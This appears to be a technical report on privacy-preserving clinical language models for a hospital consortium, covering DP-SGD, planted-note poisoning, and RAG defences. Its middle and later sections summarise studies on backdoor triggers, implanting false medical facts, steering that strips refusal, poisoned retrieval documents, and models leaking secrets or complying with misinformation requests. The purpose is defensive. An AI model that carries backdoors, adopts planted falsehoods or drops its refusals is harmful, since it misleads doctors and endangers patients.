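These failures come from DP-SGD, not from the definition of differential privacy. At ε = 13, the definition allows a single record to multiply the probability of the right answer by more than 400,000, so it sets effectively no limit on learning a fact with 60 records.

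The experiment's settings were also very unfavourable. Each batch had only 64 records on average. If the researchers used the smallest GPT-2 and froze its embeddings, they trained about 85 million parameters. At ε = 13 the noise level was σ = 0.7, so the noise in each step had a length of about 0.7 × √85,000,000 × C, or 6,500C, where C is the clipping length. The clipped gradients of 64 records can add up to at most 64C, about a hundredth of the length of the noise.

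The hospitals can do much better with 200,000 notes and one million trainable parameters. If they train for 1,000 steps with batches of 4,000 notes, a noise level of about σ = 2.5 gives roughly ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At each step, the noise has a length of about 2,500C, while the gradients can add up to as much as 4,000C.

The signal from a dose that appears in 500 notes would also exceed the noise in its own direction. Each note enters about 20 batches, so the 500 notes can move the parameters by up to 10,000C over the whole run, while the noise in that direction accumulates to only about 80C. The actual movement will be smaller because gradients are shorter than C once the model has partly learned the dose, and they don't all point the same way. The hospitals therefore still have to measure the result, but the GPT-2 thresholds are not a reason to conclude that the hospitals will fail.

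VaultGemma's settings show that DP-SGD can suppress repeated facts even at large scale. If its 13 trillion training tokens form about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence entered about four batches. Over the run, the noise in any one direction grew to 0.614 × √100,000, or 194 times the clipping norm C. Even if every gradient from the sequences containing a fact has full length and points the same way, it takes about 48 such sequences to match that noise. The definition of differential privacy stops limiting the fact's influence once five sequences contain it.

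### Why rare cases matter for average accuracy

Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that facts that appear only once can matter a great deal together, so their rarity alone isn't a good reason for the hospitals to accept losing them. Many kinds of data consist of a few common types of case and a long tail of rare ones. When a type appears once in n records, a learner can't tell whether it is an outlier that will never recur or a type that occurs about once in every n cases. To do well on the second kind, the learner has to memorise both.

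Feldman gives an example with 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 types, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only one of their type. Each such record that a classifier fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of records. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that can't memorise still guesses one in ten of these records correctly. The total added error is therefore about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The best possible error is about 15%, so preventing memorisation raises it to about 22%.

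This theorem concerns labels, not free text, and assumes that a rare type's label is hard to infer from the other types. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and text that support the theory, but says it is unclear whether the theory applies beyond such long-tailed settings. If it applies to clinical notes, the loss of accuracy mainly affects patients with uncommon conditions, for whom the model has the fewest similar cases to learn from.

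### Ways to keep more facts

Public pre-training has the best supporting evidence. When Ramesh and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles from GPT-J's original training data, the average FactScore was 30.4% without privacy, 29.5% at ε = 16 and 30.6% at ε = 8, so private fine-tuning had not noticeably damaged what the model already knew. This makes it less risky for the hospitals to train the model on a public drug reference first and then fine-tune it on the notes. They should still test the model's doses directly, because the experiment trained only a few added parameters and measured general encyclopaedia knowledge. The privacy guarantee also covers only the notes, so the pre-training text must be safe to reveal.

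More private data helps by allowing larger batches at the same ε. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best use of a computing budget under differential privacy is usually a much smaller model with much larger batches than in ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues cite an example from that work in which the best private model has about 100 million parameters and the best non-private one about 10 billion. A smaller model also has less room to store facts. More notes about common drugs will not lift the limit on a fact that only one note contains. The hospitals would have to give the model a document containing that fact when a doctor asks about it.

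Copying important notes, as Miao and Kearns did with training examples, doesn't help. Treating the copies as separate records weakens the privacy guarantee for the original note, while clipping them together as one record prevents them from changing the model any more than the original could.

Changing the unit of privacy changes which facts a model can learn, but privacy and accuracy still conflict. Suppose a rare drug reaction appears in ten notes about one patient. If the unit is the note, the reaction counts as ten records and the model may learn it. If the unit is the patient, it counts as one, and at ε = 1 the model can hardly learn it. The stronger guarantee is meant to have this effect, because a reaction seen in one patient could identify that person. A standard dose in the notes of 500 patients counts as 500 units, so the model can still learn it in principle. Sinha and McKenna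 recommend protecting each user's data as a whole when it is clear whose data is whose, as it is for patients.

The last option is to let the model decline to answer. If a model would make ten claims, four of them true, withholding four false claims and one true one raises its FactScore from 40% to 60%. The model must be able to identify claims that are likely to be false, and privacy seems to weaken that ability too. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, 2023) studied classifiers that can abstain. Several popular methods worked badly because they leaked additional private information. A method that compares saved versions of the model from a single private training run suited differential privacy well, because the guarantee already covers those versions. Private classifiers could match the accuracy of non-private ones only by leaving many more inputs unanswered,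 and that number grew as ε shrank.

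## Factual training, planted falsehoods and resistance to harmful requests

The training loss doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, so a model that can learn facts from a few documents can also learn falsehoods that way. If the hospitals choose their privacy settings so that 50 notes are enough to teach the model a dose, about 50 planted notes can teach it a wrong one, unless other notes contradict them. Differential privacy gives a useful guarantee only against a few planted notes, about two at ε = 1. Factual training can also reduce robustness by making a language model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

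### How much planted text is enough

Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-J, by adding AI-generated medical misinformation. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data increased harmful medical completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, the team's institution, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

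In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a different behaviour, a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents was enough at every model size, while 100 was too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so more clean data did not dilute the attack. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger, using a hundred times more clean data also barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

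The hospitals should therefore consider the number of planted notes rather than their percentage. For the largest model in that experiment, 0.001% of the training data would be about 1,500 documents. The same percentage of the hospitals' data would be two notes, while the four malicious hospitals hold 20,000 notes.

Neither study shows how many notes it takes to teach a wrong dose. Every note that states the right dose trains the model against the wrong one, whereas clean documents don't train the model against the backdoor because none of them contains its trigger. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the backdoor study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

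Experiments that implant false facts directly give very different numbers:

- *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B adopted false facts at a rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.
- *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a fact typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that implausible facts need more.
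- Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 short statements of each false fact. The models then preferred the false answer to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. A planted fact passes more easily when the model chooses between two named answers than when it answers the open-ended questions in *Believe It or Not*.

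In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 established facts, with a fixed share of the text giving a plausible wrong answer. When 10% of the text was false, the models preferred the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was.

If the share of false statements also decides the outcome in clinical notes, an attacker needs fewer false notes to corrupt a rare fact than a common one. To reach a 90% share, the attacker needs 90 false notes for a drug dose that ten honest notes mention, and 4,500 for one that 500 honest notes mention. But being well known does not by itself protect a fact, since at the same share of false statements, the models' preferences shifted more for common facts than for specialised ones.

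### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Asking a model about a fact directly can give a misleading picture of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and trained matching control models on the true ones. They then tested the models in a game where a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cards. Although the poisoned models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the controls. Other errors also increased, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. For Gemma-2-9B, overall accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%.

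The opposite mismatch is more worrying for the hospitals, because a model can answer correctly and still make wrong decisions. In a smaller test, Tian and Rizoiu tried two ways of repairing poisoned Qwen models. Further training on text without the false statements didn't help, and the number of prompts with false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, and the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But after this correction, accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, slightly below chance, for models whose original training had replaced the true statements with false ones. It was 82.7% for models originally trained on both, and 88.4% for unpoisoned models given the same correction.

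These repair results come from only three runs, but they are a good reason to save a copy of the model before training on each new batch of notes. If the hospitals discover planted notes, they can retrain from that copy without them. Retraining uses more of the privacy budget, because each genuine note then contributes to two models.

### Filtering and corroboration

Source filtering works best when the hospitals already know which sources to trust. For example, they can take standard doses from a public drug reference and ignore conflicting doses in the notes. When a fact appears only in the notes, they know which hospital wrote it but not whether that hospital is malicious. Filtering by content may not help either. Churina and colleagues point out that existing filters are designed to detect content such as spam and toxicity, not plausible contradictions of established facts.

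If at most four hospitals are malicious, a corroboration rule that requires a claim to appear in notes from five different hospitals guarantees at least one honest source. Filtering by content can't guarantee this. The rule has to count hospitals, not notes, because one hospital can write the same claim in 500 notes. It also depends on honest hospitals writing their notes independently, since an honest doctor may copy a false claim from a transferred patient's file.

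Requiring at least five hospitals to record a claim would remove much of the rare knowledge in the notes. If each of the 36 honest hospitals independently has a 30% chance of recording a certain drug reaction, the reaction passes the test 99% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it passes only about 3% of the time, even though nearly two hospitals record it on average. The hospitals could have an expert review claims that fail the test instead of deleting them.

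Corroboration, like other filters that compare notes with one another, can weaken differential privacy, because adding a single note from a fifth hospital can cause the filter to accept every other note that makes the same claim. The hospitals can avoid this by checking claims only against public sources.

Language models don't reliably apply a corroboration rule themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting documents in the prompt. The models preferred information from institutions such as governments and newspapers, but repeating information from less credible sources reversed this preference.

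Another option is to check the finished model's answers. Alber and colleagues compared generated medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, this screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The second figure depends on how common harmful content is. If the test contained equal amounts of harmful and harmless content, the screen wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless content. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 others. The wrongly flagged answers would probably include many true but rare facts, which a database of established knowledge is least likely to contain.

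Searching for a specific planted detail is less reliable. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the planted figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight false accounts.

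### Preference training, truthfulness and secrets

Training can make a model less truthful even without an attacker. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured the effects of preference training on four older models, Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25%. The drop appears to be relative, so a model that had answered 30% of the questions correctly would fall to about 22%.

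Most of the loss came from the first stage, in which developers fine-tune the model on the preferred answers. This teaches the model to imitate answers that people liked, whether or not they are true. If the hospitals use doctors' choices, they should therefore check the preferred answers for accuracy before training on them, and test the model after each stage.

The researchers told each model a piece of personal information, asked it to keep the information private, and then asked for it. Privacy leakage rose by an average of 12%, mostly in the second stage of training, when the model learns from comparisons between answers. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness makes a model more likely to comply with the latest request. Neither differential privacy for the training data nor randomised preference labels would prevent this leak, because the personal information is in the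 conversation.

More recent models can also comply with requests at the expense of truth. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 study based on 550 common drugs, found that language models do not reliably resist requests to write medical misinformation, even when they have the information needed to recognise the error. In this case, the truthful response is also to refuse. A model that can identify two names as the same drug should refuse to write that one is a safer substitute for the other.

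### How greater truthfulness can weaken refusal

Making a model more truthful can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two published methods that adjust a model's internal activations to make its answers more truthful. Both improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA, but the model also complied with more of the requests in AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful prompts.

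To vary the size of the effect, the team fine-tuned the model on wrong answers and obtained a single direction in its activations that makes answers less truthful. Steering the activations the opposite way made answers more truthful. The table shows the results on a held-out part of TruthfulQA and the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer.

| Steering strength towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
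|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A small edit reduces refusal only slightly but also adds little truthfulness, and the edits that make the model much more truthful remove most of its resistance to harmful requests. Strong steering in any direction might weaken refusal by disrupting the model. A comparison with equally strong steering in random directions would help to show whether this disruption or the truthfulness direction itself is responsible.

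### Locating the overlap

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer fell. The head's influence is

(fall for the incorrect answer) − (fall for the correct answer)

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the incorrect answer by 0.5 and that of the correct answer by 0.1, its influence is 0.4. The positive value means the head supports the incorrect answer, so the researchers call it a hallucination head. They found refusal heads in the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful answer.

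Some heads appeared in both groups, so steering towards truthfulness weakened some of the refusal heads along with the hallucination heads. When the team suppressed 20 of the overlapping heads directly, the model complied with many more harmful requests, which is evidence that these heads contribute to refusal. The overlap alone is weaker evidence, since some of it would occur by chance. If each group contained 100 of the model's 1,024 heads, about ten would be in both even if the two functions were unrelated.

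### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Protecting whole heads would also prevent useful changes, because one head can carry several signals. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and ideally to a single concept. Their procedure is as follows:

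1. Train the autoencoder on the outputs of the attention heads, using about a billion tokens of web text and chat conversations.
2. Find the features that most influence refusal, using about 200 harmful prompts and the model's refusals.
3. Find the features that most influence hallucination, using 500 questions paired with wrong answers.
4. Discard any feature on both lists, and keep the remaining refusal features.
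5. At every step of fine-tuning, remove the part of the gradient that lies along the refusal features.

For a single refusal direction u of length 1, the last step replaces the gradient g with g − (g · u)u. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (2, 1), then g · u is 2, and the new gradient is (0.8, −0.6). This is at right angles to u, so the update no longer moves the model along the refusal direction. *Defenses at Odds* used a similar remedy for overwriting, penalising changes that reversed an earlier defence.

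The team fine-tuned two models on a dataset of commonsense questions. The table compares the constrained method with ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters. The commonsense score is for the fine-tuning task, and the TruthfulQA score is for choosing the one correct option.

| Model and training | Commonsense questions | TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
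|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before fine-tuning | 45.8% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 80.8% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, constrained | 82.7% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 74.8% | 47.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 85.0% | 43.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constrained | 85.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The constrained models were both more truthful and better at refusing than the ordinary fine-tuned ones, so the trade-off is not inevitable. The differences are small on this harmless dataset. On AdvBench, Llama's improvement is about a dozen prompts out of 500, and the gains in truthfulness over the original models are only about two points. The constraint also reduced average accuracy across seven tasks, by 1.3 points for Llama and 2.1 points for Qwen compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

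The evidence is stronger when the fine-tuning data is poisoned. Mahmoud and colleagues added harmful instructions with harmful answers, equal to 10% of the dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning, attack success on AdvBench was 55.2% for Llama and 14.0% for Qwen. The constraint reduced it to 4.0% and zero, and raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 3.8 and 13.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting randomly chosen features reduced attack success only to 40.0% and 12.9%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right features. However, the constrained method had an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because it used 200 harmful prompts to choose which features to protect.

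The hospitals would also have to check that the model doesn't refuse too much. A doctor may need to know the lethal dose of a drug to treat an overdose, and a model that refuses to answer would be useless in that emergency even if AdvBench rates it as safe. Their tests should include legitimate questions that sound dangerous.

The constraint is compatible with DP-SGD in principle, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the combination. The server can add the privacy noise first and then remove the part of the noisy gradient that lies along the refusal features. If the features come from public data, this step is post-processing and uses none of the privacy budget. It also removes the noise that would otherwise disturb those features. The published method took its 500 questions from the fine-tuning data, so the hospitals would have to write theirs from the public drug reference instead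 of the notes.

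## Grounding answers in private and possibly poisoned documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets the hospitals keep facts in a store of documents instead of teaching the model every fact. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and adds them to the model's prompt.

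Retrieval helps most with facts that a model fails to learn in private training. DP-SGD can fail to teach a model even a dose repeated in many notes, but the model can read the dose from a single retrieved note. The hospitals can also correct a dose without retraining by replacing a document. Deleting a document takes more care because its vectors can stay in the index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 RAG defences, cites tests in which deleted text could be partly reconstructed from these vectors.

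When a system takes its facts from a document store instead of the model's parameters, the store has to be protected against privacy leaks and poisoning. A privacy guarantee for the model's training doesn't cover a private document in the prompt, which the model can quote. An attacker may need only one false passage that ranks highly for a question, rather than enough text to change the parameters. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted one poisoned document among the ten that the system retrieved. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer to between 24% and 65% of questions, depending on the model, dataset and attack. Defences at the store itself are scarce. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 42 papers mainly about attacking the stored knowledge and four mainly about defending it.

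### One vote per document

When a model reads ten documents in one prompt, any of them can change the whole answer. The hospitals could instead ask the model the same question ten times, with a different document each time, and take a vote. Each document then affects only one vote, which helps with both poisoning and privacy.

Suppose seven documents support the right dose and three support a wrong one. If an attacker replaces one of the seven, the right dose still wins the vote 6 to 4. If the attacker replaces two, the vote is tied.

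The vote is not yet private, because in a close vote a single document can decide the winner. Replacing a document can lower one count by 1 and raise the other by 1, a total change of 2. Adding Laplace noise of scale 2 to each count therefore gives ε = 1 for one answer. (Laplace noise is random noise whose probability falls exponentially with its size.) If the right answer leads by g votes and the noise has scale b, the wrong answer wins with probability

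(2 + g/b)/4 · e^(−g/b)

| Vote, right answer first | Wrong answer wins at ε = 1 | Wrong answer wins at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 13.5% | 45% |
| 6 to 4 | 27.6% | 47.5% |
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 to 4 | 0.00005% | 18% |

Replacing one document in the 7 to 3 vote does not change the winner when there is no noise, but it doubles the chance of a wrong answer with noise at ε = 1. A larger lead protects against both noise and poisoning, but it requires many documents that state the same fact.

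A correct answer that appears in only one document usually loses the vote. If the other nine documents support a different answer, the correct one wins only 2.7% of the time at ε = 1. A better voting rule can't fix this, because a rule that accepted an answer from a single document would also accept one from a single planted document, and its output would reveal whether that document was in the store.

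This simplified example assumes two possible answers, a model that reads every document correctly, and documents that all address the question. With more possible answers, noise is more likely to cause a wrong one to be chosen. Copies of the same mistake also count as separate votes, so each hospital should get only one vote per question, as in the corroboration rule.

### Releasing only common keywords

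Blocking direct quotations is a simpler way to protect the notes, but it doesn't work well. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes any sequence of eight words copied from a protected document. It completely stopped long verbatim copying, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3-8B. The figure after one question was 3.3%, so a single-question test would have missed most of the leak.

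Tang, Flemings and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the voting idea to answers in free text. Their method, DP-KSA, works as follows:

1. Retrieve the 80 documents most relevant to the question.
2. Have the model answer the question 80 times, using one document each time.
3. For each word, count how many of the answers contain it.
4. Rank the words by count, and use a noisy choice to find a place in the ranking with a large gap between one count and the next.
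5. Run a noisy test of whether the gap is larger than 2. If it passes, release the words above the gap as keywords. If it fails, release none.
6. Have the model answer the question again, using only the released keywords.

Step 5 is an instance of propose-test-release. Suppose "5" appears in 62 answers, "mg" in 60 and the next most common word in 25. The gap between the second and third words is 35, and replacing one document can shrink it by at most 2, so no single document can change which two words lead. Seventeen planted documents couldn't change the top two either, but they could make the test fail, which would block the release of the keywords. Tang and colleagues did not test poisoning.

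The evaluation of DP-KSA used 100 questions from each of two public collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with Wikipedia as the document store. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The privacy budget for each answer ranged from ε = 1 to 8, with δ = 10⁻⁴. With Llama 3.2 3B on Natural Questions, F1 was 21.7 without documents, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. On TriviaQA, F1 rose from 55.1 without documents to 56.9 at ε = 5. At ε = 1 on Natural Questions, DP-KSA did no better than using no documents, and sometimes did worse.

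These gains are small given only 100 questions, and the gain of less than one point at ε = 2 could easily be chance. F1 is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, since an answer of "100 mg" gets half credit when the right answer is "10 mg". More capable models made better use of the keywords, and at ε = 3 a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly matched ordinary RAG. The smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better without keywords.

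When the test in step 5 fails, DP-KSA answers from the model's own knowledge. A doctor could mistake this for an answer based on the hospitals' notes. The privacy guarantee already covers the test result, so there is no additional privacy loss if the system notifies the doctor that it found no usable support.

### Privacy over many questions

DP-KSA's guarantee covers one answer. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, compared the published guarantees of five systems and found that the same ε can mean very different things. Three of the systems use part of the privacy budget on every answer, so their ε values add up:

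| System | What the published ε covers | Published ε | Bound after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | 2 to 40 | 200 to 4,000 |
| DP-RAG | One answer | About 5 | About 500 |
| DP-KSA | One answer | 1 to 8 | 100 to 800 |
| MURAG | All answers | 10 | 10 |
| DP-SynRAG | A synthetic document store and all answers from it | 10 | 10 |

Tighter privacy accounting helps little at these budgets. For 100 answers at ε = 1 each, the best general theorem lowers the total from 100 to about 83.5, but at ε = 3 or more per answer it barely lowers the total. The hospitals could instead divide a fixed budget among the questions. With a total of ε = 10, each of 100 questions gets 0.1, and the wrong dose then wins the 7 to 3 vote 45% of the time.

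*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MURAG, which gives each document its own privacy budget because most questions concern only a few documents. Each question uses some of the budget of every document whose relevance exceeds a fixed threshold, and the system stops using a document once its budget is gone. In the main experiments, each document could be used for one question. With a total ε of 10 over 100 questions, MURAG usually did better than a model without documents. Applying a one-answer method to each question needed a total ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy.

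The drawback is that popular documents disappear. Zhang calculates that a document used by 1% of questions has an even chance of still being available after about seventy questions, while one used by 25% has an even chance after fewer than three. Notes about a common drug would therefore disappear first. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as documents, which can be done without further privacy loss. However, if noise or poisoning made the first answer wrong, the system would repeat the mistake.

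DP-SynRAG uses its privacy budget once, to write a synthetic version of the document store. The hospitals can then ask any number of questions without using more of it, as long as the system never reads the real notes again. The system can't retrieve any fact that is missing from the synthetic version.

All five guarantees protect documents, not patients. For a patient with ten notes, the general bound raises MURAG's ε from 10 to 100. Combining each patient's notes into one document would solve this but change what the software retrieves and the model reads. Wu and colleagues tested MURAG at ε = 10 with an attack that asks 30 questions to find out whether a document is in the store. The attack did no better than chance, but Zhang, who also worked on MURAG, points out that the guarantee would allow an almost perfect attack.

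Showing the private sources behind an answer conflicts with differential privacy. A system has zero probability of displaying a note that isn't in its store, so the definition of differential privacy limits the probability of displaying a note that is in the store to at most δ, whatever the value of ε. Under this guarantee, a doctor can't check an answer against the original note. The system can still cite public sources, such as a drug reference.

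### Filtering out poisoned documents

RAGSentinel removes suspicious documents after retrieval and gives the rest to the model in a single prompt. It works as follows:

1. Run the question through a separate language model, first alone and then with each document, and record how each document shifts that model's internal activations.
2. Shorten unusually large shifts, then subtract the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic the documents share.
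3. Find the geometric median of the results, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
4. Score each document by how far its direction differs from the median's and from those of its nearest neighbours.
5. Keep the documents with the lowest scores, up to half of those retrieved.

The method borrows from robust aggregation in distributed training, with documents in place of participants. Quan and colleagues prove that it keeps only clean documents if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, the clean ones cluster together, and the poisoned ones lie far enough from that cluster.

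The last condition is demanding. If one of ten documents is poisoned, the theorem requires its distance from the average of the honest ones to be more than 12 times the largest distance between any two honest ones. The hospitals can't check this for a real question without knowing which document is poisoned. RAGSentinel missed some poisoned documents in the experiments, so the conditions don't always hold.

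RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, is a certified defence more similar to the vote. It has the model answer from each document separately, then combines the answers. Its guarantee assumes a limit on the number of poisoned documents. The table shows how the two defences performed with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each dataset. The attack poisoned one of the ten retrieved documents.

| Dataset and measure | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
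|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, accuracy without attack | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Natural Questions, attack success | 38% | 6% | 3% |
| HotpotQA, accuracy without attack | 76% | 55% | 61% |
| HotpotQA, attack success | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| MS MARCO, accuracy without attack | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| MS MARCO, attack success | 32% | 6% | 5% |

Both defences reduce accuracy when there is no attack. The loss is largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Answering from each document separately makes such questions harder, and a filter may discard a document that contains a necessary fact. RobustRAG was also slower, taking about 3.2 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 1.0 for RAGSentinel and 0.5 without a defence.

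RAGSentinel becomes less reliable well before poisoned documents reach a majority. In tests with Mistral-7B, attack success stayed below 14% when two of ten documents were poisoned, but with four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one. An attacker needs a majority only among the retrieved documents, not in the whole store. For example, if only three honest notes mention a rare drug, an attacker can outnumber them by planting four.

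*PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves extra documents to dilute the poisoned ones and certifies a limit on how far the poisoned ones can shift the meaning of the retrieved material. That limit may not prevent a wrong dose, since a passage that says 10 mg is very similar in meaning to one that says 100 mg.

RAGSentinel provides no privacy, because the model still reads the remaining notes in full. Like other filters that compare notes with one another, it would also weaken the guarantee of a private vote that follows it. Replacing one document could change all five that the filter keeps, which here would raise ε from 1 to 5. RobustRAG is easier to combine with privacy noise because each document already affects only its own answer.

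### Tests of privacy, poisoning and accuracy together

A search found no study that tests differential privacy, poisoning and factual accuracy on the same RAG system. DP-KSA's evaluation covers differential privacy and accuracy, and RAGSentinel's covers poisoning and accuracy. Of the 118 defences that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 47 are evaluated mainly on resistance to manipulation or the tracing of sources, and only 21 mainly on whether protected content leaks. They note that a system can resist every poisoning attack and still quote its private documents word for word.

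*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closest to testing privacy, robustness and accuracy together. It tests one system against attacks that extract documents, a membership inference attack and eight poisoning attacks, using emails and medical, legal and financial text. It measures attack success, the amount of leaked material, recall and F1, which don't show whether the system's ordinary answers are true or how accuracy changes with ε. Liu and colleagues also cite a system by Pallerla and colleagues that defends against several kinds of attack at once, so a broader joint test may exist.

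### Choosing between weights and retrieval

Public facts such as standard doses belong in a curated reference that the system retrieves from. Retrieving them uses none of the privacy budget, lets doctors see the source, and makes corrections easy. Training the model on the same reference can help it understand the documents, but the retrieved text should supply the dose.

The best way to handle a private fact depends on how many patients share it. A doctor who asks about a patient's allergy needs the exact note, which neither private training nor a private vote can supply. The doctor is entitled to see it, so the hospitals need access control rather than differential privacy. The system should check permissions before it retrieves anything. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which retrieving first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. They also found that if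 the system treats unlabelled documents as open, verbatim copying returns when only 12.5% of documents lack labels.

Private training is better for learning a pattern that appears in hundreds of patients' notes, such as a common side effect, if doctors will ask many questions. Training uses the hospitals' privacy budget once, and later answers add no privacy loss because they are post-processing. Private retrieval suits a small number of questions about notes that change often. If the hospitals use the same notes for both, the privacy budgets add up, so training at ε = 1 and retrieval at ε = 10 give a total of ε = 11.

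Disputed facts should stay in documents, because a model's weights don't record who said what. *Architecture Matters* (2026) found that a system that searches repeatedly and compares what it finds was the most promising design for handling ordinary errors, such as outdated or conflicting entries. But when attackers planted text that called the correct information outdated, the system gave their answer to 43.8% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Its wrong answers often repeated the attackers' wording.

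For a disputed dose, the hospitals could show the noisy vote tally instead of only the winner. The noise in the example protects both counts, so showing the tally weakens the privacy guarantee no more than naming the winner does. A doctor who sees a tally of roughly 6 to 4 knows to check the public reference or ask a pharmacist.

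## How to evaluate the combined design

Published experiments rarely measure privacy, robustness and factual accuracy on the same system, so the hospitals have to test their own combination. They can do it in this order:

1. Set a minimum level for each property before any results arrive.
2. Train the model with each protection on and off, to find out which ones interfere with each other.
3. Test every property on the finished system.
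4. Attack one property by way of another.
5. Report the achievable combinations of results, with their uncertainty.

### Switching each protection on and off

Suppose the three protections are DP-SGD, robust aggregation and adversarial training, while the drug reference and the document store stay the same throughout. Each protection can be on or off, so a factorial design, which tests every combination, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Runs of the same configuration still differ by chance because each generates its random numbers from a different seed. With three seeds per configuration, the hospitals need 24 runs.

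For any two protections, the interaction is

(both − first alone) − (second alone − neither)

Each bracket is the effect of adding the second protection, once with the first already in place and once without it. Here is an invented example for factual accuracy:

| | No adversarial training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 56% | 55% |
| Differential privacy | 54% | 49% |

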